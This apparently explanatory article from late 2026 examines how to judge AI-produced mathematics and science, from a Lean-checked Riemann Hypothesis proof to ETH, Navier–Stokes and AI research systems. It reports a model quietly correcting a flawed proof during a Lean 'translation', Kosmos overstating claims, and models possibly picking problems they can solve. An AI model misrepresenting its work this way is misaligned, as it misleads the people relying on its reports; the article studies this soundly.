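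Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files without errors, found that the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and published a log of his checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives some of the details. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, passed every file, though five of them hit a limit on computing steps and had to be rerun with a higher one. Sutherland also tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This guards against a faulty definition, since a theorem about the wrong function would be unlikely to imply them.

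On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the two organisations that support their work. "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct," it began its assessment, and it went on to certify both the statement and the proof. The full text appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). It gives these grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and in number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
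2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Because the export was inert, meaning that it contained no code that could run, nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

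Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. Unlike agreement between ordinary kernels, these proofs guard against a flaw in Lean's rules.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log showed the official kernel still checking the full export on 22 November, although the joint statement a day earlier had listed that kernel among those that accepted it. Other people may have finished the same check before Sutherland. Even without the official kernel's result, the independent checkers had accepted the whole proof.

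Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. An error in Mathlib's definition is also possible, but less likely after so many specialists had read it. We cannot calculate the remaining risk as we could for Freivalds' check for matrices, because it comes from human mistakes in software and definitions rather than from random choices. Before the joint statement came out, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said he was "98 or 99 percent certain." The main doubt he raised was whether the code proved the intended theorem, and the later checks covered this.

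### What people disputed afterwards

The later arguments were about how Alpöge had presented the proof and whether he should have released it, and none identified an error. He had written that a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also accepted complaints about the code, which he described as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Untidy or unnecessary steps make a formal proof longer and harder to study, but they don't make it invalid.

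The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Lean certificate alone meets none of these requirements, so the institute's silence until they are met is not evidence against the proof.

On the same day as Alpöge's note, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the general hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, had been reading the draft for months and considered it credible, with no major gaps. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission.

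A mathematician could read Masullo's proof but couldn't be sure that every step was valid, whereas every step of Alpöge's had passed the checkers before anyone could explain how the argument worked.

### Navier–Stokes and the external force

OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a conventional paper and a Lean proof.

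*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) sets out the main theorem. For a fluid of any viscosity that starts at rest, there is a smooth external force that makes the fluid's speed grow without limit as time approaches 1. The force acts only within a bounded region, and the fluid's total kinetic energy stays finite.

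The official problem allows such a force in an example of breakdown, so the theorem answers the question as the Clay Institute posed it. But a newspaper reader who learned that "fluids can blow up" might assume that no outside force was acting on the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't prevent that misunderstanding, because the statement Lean confirmed includes the force, and someone has to read the statement to notice it.

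OpenAI's construction relies heavily on the force. It starts with a flow that breaks down, then defines the force as whatever makes the equations balance. Almost any smooth flow would satisfy the equations with some force chosen this way. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth right up to the moment of breakdown.

Constantin and colleagues asked whether the same method could work without a force. In OpenAI's flow, the speed grows at particular rates in different directions, and a shrinking core around the point of breakdown is perfectly symmetric about an axis. They proved that a flow with both features can't break down at that point if the force is zero.

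1. With no force, the flow at any moment before the breakdown is *analytic*, which means that its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere nearby.
2. Symmetry in the core therefore spreads to the surrounding fluid.
3. A symmetric flow whose speed grows at those rates stays smooth, so it doesn't break down after all.

This shows that OpenAI's method needs the force, but it doesn't show that every possible breakdown needs it. Constantin and colleagues also say they have not verified OpenAI's construction.

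Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a breakdown with no force on 20 November, in a 79-page paper. If both papers are right, the new flow must lack at least one of the two features. In a blog post on the same day's announcements, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), Tao ranks the result as less "digested" than a companion result on fluids without viscosity, but more so than the Riemann proof. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge and Buckmaster's result depended on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Until others can examine that certificate, the claim has weaker support than OpenAI's theorem.

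### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI described its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its papers. Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician, and his two co-authors compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't always match.

One lemma in the paper bounds a certain function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in Lean needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. The paper also bounds the effect of pressure with a formula, while the Lean proof uses one with an extra quantity and derives it by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues used OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra to help find these differences.

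They also show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave the model an invalid proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

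If a developer rewards a model only for code that compiles, training encourages the model to replace any argument that doesn't work. That helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem and do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Their two examples are intermediate results, and the first may matter little in practice, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. Still, the differences affect what other mathematicians can safely reuse. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on OpenAI's main theorem, and it is reasonable to rely on the Lean certificate for that. Someone who used the lemma with m + 4 derivatives would be relying on the written proof, and should check it as they would any other.

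As with Heegner's proof, the truth of the theorem doesn't settle whether the written argument is sound. That question didn't arise for Alpöge's Riemann proof because he had not published a written argument for the Lean code to match.

### A proof that no mathematician has checked

Another claimed proof, concerning Valiant's conjecture, carries a blunter warning. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts, so computers can work out large determinants quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

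According to its repository, no human mathematician has checked the claimed proof. If the proof were in ordinary language, an evaluator would have little more than the claimant's word. A Lean proof could still be convincing, but only if people had checked the formal statement. Here that would take more care than copying a definition from a textbook, because the conjecture allows a different calculation for each size of grid. If the formal version mistakenly required one fixed calculation to handle every size, it would be trivially true that none exists, and a proof of it would be as worthless as the altered twin prime theorem.

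Buzzard's questions also remain open for many other results. In November, he noted that nobody had yet run the comparison and kernel tests on many of the AI proofs OpenAI released in October.

### Knowing that a theorem holds and knowing why

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976, Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis was true. A certificate for the hypothesis would supply that guarantee, and someone using the test wouldn't need to know how the proof works. It would also confirm the many other theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis.

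Some mathematicians think releasing a proof in this state was a mistake. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. A declaration initiated in September by 25 Fields medalists had already described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. On this view, people wanted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis largely for the ideas it would bring, since most already believed the hypothesis was true.

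Buzzard made a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem. He had a five-year grant to formalise its proof when Anthropic's Claude agents did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. He compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the new code made people more certain of something they already knew.

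Others see the certificate as a beginning. Sutherland called Alpöge's result "an historic moment". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand. But he acknowledged that 17 million lines of code would not satisfy mathematicians and that extracting the ideas would take years. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument greatly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon posted a draft explaining some of the methods.

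There is a precedent for learning from a proof after a machine has checked it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, still had doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin set out to check it in Lean. According to Lean (2026), the team verified the proof with only minor corrections and also simplified it, without fully understanding it at the time. Scholze said Lean had helped them find their way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

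The Riemann proof is far longer, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that within two weeks people had cut it to about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with more aggressive compression. Some Fields medallists were beginning to understand it, according to the article.

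## What happens when an AI proof contradicts experts or lacks a full machine check?

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis when Claude's proof of it appeared. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which most computer scientists believed. The same month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, with Lean proofs for fewer than half of the main results, and announced a 1,147-page proof that it did not release.

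| Claim | Written argument | Lean proof | Who can look for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH is false | Public | Public | Anyone |
| Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Public | Public for about 42% of main results | Anyone |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Withheld | None released | A committee of five physicists |

### What is the Exponential Time Hypothesis?

3-SAT is a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each about at most three switches. One rule might be "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Better algorithms are faster, but until October even the best proven limit on their running time grew by a fixed factor with each extra switch.

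Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed in 1999 that this growth is unavoidable. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states ETH as the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in time 2^(cn), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. To refute it, someone would have to show that for every c above zero, however small, some algorithm does solve every 3-SAT puzzle in that time.

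Researchers use ETH to argue that other problems are hard too, by showing that a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said a refutation could affect about 50 of his papers.

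Those 800 papers assume ETH rather than test it, so they don't count as 800 pieces of evidence for it. The main evidence was that nobody had found a much faster algorithm, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people had looked. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). ETH had at least one prominent doubter, Ryan Williams of MIT, who told AFP that he felt "vindicated" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*).

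### A faster algorithm that nobody can time

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a puzzle of three switches. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because both rules involve switch 2, we can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply, as we could if the rules had no switch in common.

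The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with the blend (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, where T is adjustable. At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. For each setting of the switches, a rule scores 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, with values in between for blends. Multiplying the two rules' scores for each setting and summing the products over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T.

1. At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
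2. The total falls by 2 for each unit that T rises.
3. Following the line back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle.

In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve. The algorithm computes points on it, and its slopes, at dial positions where the puzzle nearly splits into small groups. It then works out the value at T = 0. OpenAI's other method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, is slightly faster. Its running time is

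2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The dial method has (log log n)² in place of log log n. In both cases the O hides a constant that the paper doesn't state. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, which is enough to refute ETH.

But the fraction shrinks very slowly. It is still about one third at n = 10¹²⁶, so if the hidden constant were 3, the guarantee would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dias and Lima also worked out the constants in the proof of this faster method for puzzles with only a few rules per switch. The guarantee there becomes useful only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

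The evidence for this claim has to come from the proof because nobody can test it by timing the algorithm against older ones, whereas astronomers could test the prediction of Neptune with a telescope.

### What the Lean proofs leave open

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Lean proof covers only the slower of these two running times, the one with (log log n)². The exponent still falls below cn for every c, so the weaker theorem would also refute ETH. Only the written proof covers the faster running time.

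Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper. However, Novaknown reports that AI models wrote the proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed argument. Copies of a model are likely to miss the same mistakes, so this review adds little.

Another gap was that both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give running times for an ordinary computer. This gap was unlikely to hide a serious error, because an ordinary computer can imitate such a machine with little extra work. On 6 November, Carlos Toledo, who is independent of both labs, reported checks that closed it. Claude largely wrote his tools and the added proof, and some connecting steps are still in prose.

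Someone also has to confirm that the formal statements describe ETH. Totó Busnello, a volunteer, read both labs' statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. According to Novaknown, Toledo acknowledges that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

### How independent were the two refutations?

Anthropic says its model found the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Novaknown gives the same date for OpenAI's result. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October, so if those dates are right, neither model had the other's paper to work from. Both companies announced their results on 26 October.

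The models had probably learned from much of the same research, though, and the two papers give exactly the same running time, so their methods may be similar enough to contain the same mistake. If the labs had published only the models' claims that ETH is false, the second claim would have added little evidence to the first. But each lab supplied a proof that others can check, and ETH is false if either proof is correct.

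Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a third proof in late November, a self-contained refutation of 18 pages. They say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions. Their proof is therefore not independent of AI, but two people now take responsibility for it, and specialists can read it much faster than OpenAI's sixty pages. If it is correct, ETH is false even if both labs' written proofs contain errors, just as Baker's and Stark's proofs established Heegner's theorem before anyone had vindicated Heegner's own proof.

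### What have the reviewers concluded?

OpenAI recruited Williams to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. When they opened a public discussion of the claim, they warned that their involvement "should not be taken as certification". By 28 November they had issued no verdict and set no date for one, though they had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year.

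Other experts changed their minds without waiting. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume" ETH was "toast". Impagliazzo told *Science* that he was not completely certain. His caution is reasonable, because readers can miss an error for a long time. A serious mistake in László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months until Harald Helfgott found it, and Babai then repaired it. But Babai's proof had no Lean version, so that delay is better evidence about the written ETH proofs than about the formal ones.

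Researchers are divided in how they write about ETH. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says the two papers "claim to refute" it. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) treats ETH as false and revives a conjecture that had seemed false only because people assumed ETH. The conjecture concerns how quickly a computer can divide a network into separate, fully connected groups by making at most k changes. The paper shows how to turn any fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast one for this task, so its conclusion depends on the ETH refutation being right.

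Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, disagree with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out exponents such as n^0.99 but not the new algorithm's exponent, which is only slightly smaller than n. Many results then survive in a weaker form. For example, for one large class of puzzles that can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. The older hypothesis is unproved, so another algorithm could refute it too.

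ETH is very probably false. Two labs have published Lean proofs of this, and the main remaining doubt about those proofs is whether a short formal statement means what people think it means. Two academics have also found a much simpler argument. There is less evidence that the labs' written proofs are correct, because by late November no person had publicly confirmed either one in full.

### Why three withdrawals in 722 is not an error rate

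OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts on 6 October and described them as raw research data, not finished papers. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. According to the news site Infobae, OpenAI also corrected other manuscripts whose faults had invalidated their conclusions.

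After one day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%), but nobody could have read most of the manuscripts by then. If specialists had closely examined only 60, for example, three failures would be 5% of those checked. The true share with serious errors can't be much below 0.4%, but it could be far higher. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they are weaker evidence of how often the model errs than three unrelated failures would be, but they do show how one error can spread when manuscripts build on each other.

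The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If 5% of the whole batch were wrong and every Lean-checked result were sound, about 9% of the unchecked results would be wrong. Measuring this would require separate correction counts for checked and unchecked results, which neither Retraction Watch nor Infobae gives. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

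Readers found the writing uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. A colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. These reactions don't show whether a particular proof is right, but a proof that specialists can't follow will take longer to correct.

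### Why unpublished failures matter

OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands of problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish them. The list would help evaluators judge the proofs that Lean has not checked, because each unsolved problem is another chance for the model to produce a convincing but false proof.

Suppose a model tries 500 open problems and solves 300. On each of the other 200, it has a 1% chance of producing a false proof that its developers mistake for a real one. They publish about 302 proofs, of which about two are wrong. If the model instead had to try 5,000 problems to solve 300, the 4,700 failures would yield about 47 false proofs, and about 14% of the published proofs would be wrong. A reader who sees only the published proofs can't tell which situation they are in.

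A result with a sound Lean proof and a correct formal statement is true regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve. Those failures still affect what the successes show about the model's ability. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. A computer scientist's blog post, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, estimates that for every AI proof, people have tried AI on hundreds of problems without making progress.

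Choosing the problems after seeing the results has a similar effect. Some of the questions in the October batch were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model might have chosen them itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. A model that picks its own questions can pick ones it can answer. These may still be worth answering, especially where experts had stopped looking, but success on them is a poor guide to how the model would do on a problem someone else needs solved.

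An earlier test avoided both difficulties. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how, in February, the company ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by outside mathematicians. Because outsiders had chosen the problems, OpenAI could not leave failures out of the count.

### What can outsiders infer about the Yang–Mills proof?

Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematical foundation of modern particle physics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a "shepherding committee" of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, and that they "would like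 to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

Outsiders can't be sure what the theorem is. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes it as covering theories with gauge fields and fermions (matter particles), but the prize problem concerns gauge fields alone. The result might therefore solve half of the prize problem, or a related problem instead.

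Outsiders can infer very little from the committee's silence so far. Five people would need months to check 1,147 difficult pages whether the proof was right or wrong, so a few weeks of silence is about equally likely in either case. If the committee eventually releases the proof, outsiders will learn that it convinced five specialists, but otherwise they may not find out whether it failed, or where.

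OpenAI could make the claim easier to judge without publishing the argument. It could release the exact theorem and a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript, as in the protocol by Chen and colleagues. Readers could then tell later whether anyone had changed the claim or the proof during the review, but not whether the proof was correct.

### Should the company choose the reviewers?

Chosen reviewers can do work that a crowd might not. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, shortened the argument and wrote a commentary. In the ETH case, a team spent ten days rewriting OpenAI's first version, which *Science* reported was "completely unreadable". The reviewers were also fairly well chosen, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis and had good reason to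 look for a mistake in its refutation, while Williams had long expected it to fail.

But a company can choose reviewers who are likely to be sympathetic and decide what they see. OpenAI says it won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts will get credit for their own explanations. That is fair given how hard the work is, but it also gives reviewers some interest in the result being right. Secrecy also prevents other people from finding errors. Someone found an error in the October batch within a day of its release, but nobody outside the committee can check the Yang–Mills proof. Paturi told AFP that a company's announcement "cannot substitute for the community's assessment".

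The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was an attempt to give mathematicians more say. OpenAI approached several of them about an advisory board, and they formed an independent group of nine instead. AGMAI's members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer explains that they accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that he also warned it would be naive to think AI labs won't try to use the group's statements for public relations.

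AGMAI asked mathematicians how labs should release results and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, it asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and to release any significant results responsibly. It starts from the norm that authors should understand a proof, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it, which nobody could do for 722 manuscripts in an afternoon.

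The labs did not stop after AGMAI's request, and both models found their ETH algorithms less than three weeks later, on 16 October. But OpenAI published its ETH paper and Lean files while the three reviewers were still examining them. This let Toledo and Busnello check the formal proofs, and Dias and Lima work out the constants, without waiting for a verdict from reviewers OpenAI had helped choose.

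## How can AI claims about the physical world be tested?

Carlos Toledo could check OpenAI's proof at his desk because the files contained everything he needed. But a claim about a protein or a drug can be well reasoned and still false, so someone has to compare it with a measurement. Even a match can mislead, because the model may have been trained on the answer or may have relied on a quirk of the data that won't appear in new cases. Three kinds of test guard against different mistakes.

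| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test: the model answers before it can see the answer | Copying the answer, or adjusting the claim to fit it | How much related published work gave away |
| Experiment: someone makes a new measurement that could contradict the claim | A claim that fits existing texts or data but not nature | Whether the effect has the cause or the use that people hope for |
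| Shortcut test: investigators remove or change a signal the model may be using | Success that depends on that signal | Other signals that nobody thought of |

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

The best-known blind test in biology is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published, or will soon measure, and release only the amino acid sequences. Teams submit predicted shapes before a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

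The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions. They do the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of an experiment.

AlphaFold could not have memorised the protein structures it was tested on, because nobody had published them. Its developers also couldn't choose the test proteins or leave out the failures, as a company can when it announces its own results.

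A hidden answer can still be wrong. For one protein in the 2020 contest, the best prediction scored only 47 against the structure a laboratory had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance. In 2021, Yuanpeng Janet Huang and colleagues rechecked the raw data and found that AlphaFold's model fitted them better than the laboratory's structure did.

### How much had Google's co-scientist already read?

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London ran a smaller blind test on Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The group deliberately gave it a question they had already explored in unpublished experiments, according to Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

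The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. To spread, they need a particle like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The particle has a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. cf-PICIs can make their own heads but not their own tails, yet they turn up in many species. The London group had found that cf-PICIs reach so many species because they use tails from many kinds of phage, and different tails fit different bacteria.

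Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system proposed the same mechanism. The answer came within two days and was at the top of the system's list. According to BGR, Penadés asked Google whether the system had had access to his data, and Google said it had not.

The complete hypothesis was unpublished, as early coverage such as Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025) stressed, but most of its parts were in print. *Hijacking the Hijackers* (2019) describes related pieces of DNA that travel in phage particles and move between genera. In 2023, Penadés's group reported that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had that paper. Penadés has acknowledged that all the pieces were already public, though nobody had put them together.

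In 2023, the group thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but it later found that they could also use loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist's hypothesis did not include the restriction. The system may have inferred that the restriction was wrong, or it may have overlooked it. Either way, an expert who still believed in the restriction might have rejected the correct answer as a mistake.

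The test makes copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how hard the question was. Suppose that someone who had only read the 2023 paper would name the right mechanism half the time, and that a system with scientific insight would name it nine times in ten. A correct answer is then only 1.8 times as likely to come from the system with insight as from the reader when each is asked once. To estimate how often the reader would succeed, Google could give the same question and papers to specialists who don't know the result. It would also need more than one question, as in CASP, which uses dozens of proteins in each contest.

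### Putting a claim to nature

Penadés's group already had the experiments that showed Co-Scientist was right. For a new claim, someone has to do them.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested designs and released the sequences with the results. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked, with at least one success on 14 of the targets, and puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. The comparison is rough because some targets are much easier than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the study hasn't been through outside peer review, although two outside laboratories tested the proteins. In a test like this, a protein that doesn't bind has failed, however persuasive the reasons for its design were.

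An experiment also needs a control. Google's Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might be repurposed to treat cancers, including acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top suggestions and helped choose five for the first tests. Gottweis and colleagues tested the drugs on four lines of leukaemia cells and, as a control, one line of other cells, because a poison that killed everything would pass a test on leukaemia cells alone. Several of the drugs killed leukaemia cells selectively at clinically relevant concentrations. Because oncologists helped choose the drugs, the results are evidence about their judgement as well as the system's. Gottweis and colleagues also stress that testing on cells in a dish is only a first check on a treatment.

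### How accurate is an AI's research report?

Before paying for new experiments, an evaluator can ask experts to repeat an AI's analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos*, a study of an AI system of the same name. Given a dataset and a broad goal, the system works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and reports its findings. Edison Scientific, which built the system, led the study.

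The team took 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and as refuted if they got a different result. They didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they couldn't just follow its argument. If a grader was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

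| Kind of statement | Supported |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis, or interpretation | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

The sample has only 19 synthesis statements, so the true accuracy rate for such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and probably mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy we should expect about five to be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

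This grading could also penalise an unwelcome truth. A grader who relied on the published papers would mark a statement that contradicted them as refuted, even if the papers were wrong.

A supported statement about the physical world may still be false. In one run, Kosmos analysed unpublished data on the brains of cooled mice and reached the same conclusion as the scientists who collected it. Its estimates for the 15 most important substances were almost identical to theirs (R² = 0.998). But two competent analyses of the same measurements should agree, and any fault in them would affect both analyses.

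The researchers did a harder test of another finding, about why certain neurons are vulnerable in ageing mice. Kosmos's explanation was that the neurons lose the activity of a family of genes and that immune cells then remove them. The researchers looked for the same changes in data from a different laboratory and found them in a weaker form. The changes are therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first dataset, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. To test that, someone would have to restore the genes' activity and see whether more neurons survived.

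### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for such an enzyme in a phage. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

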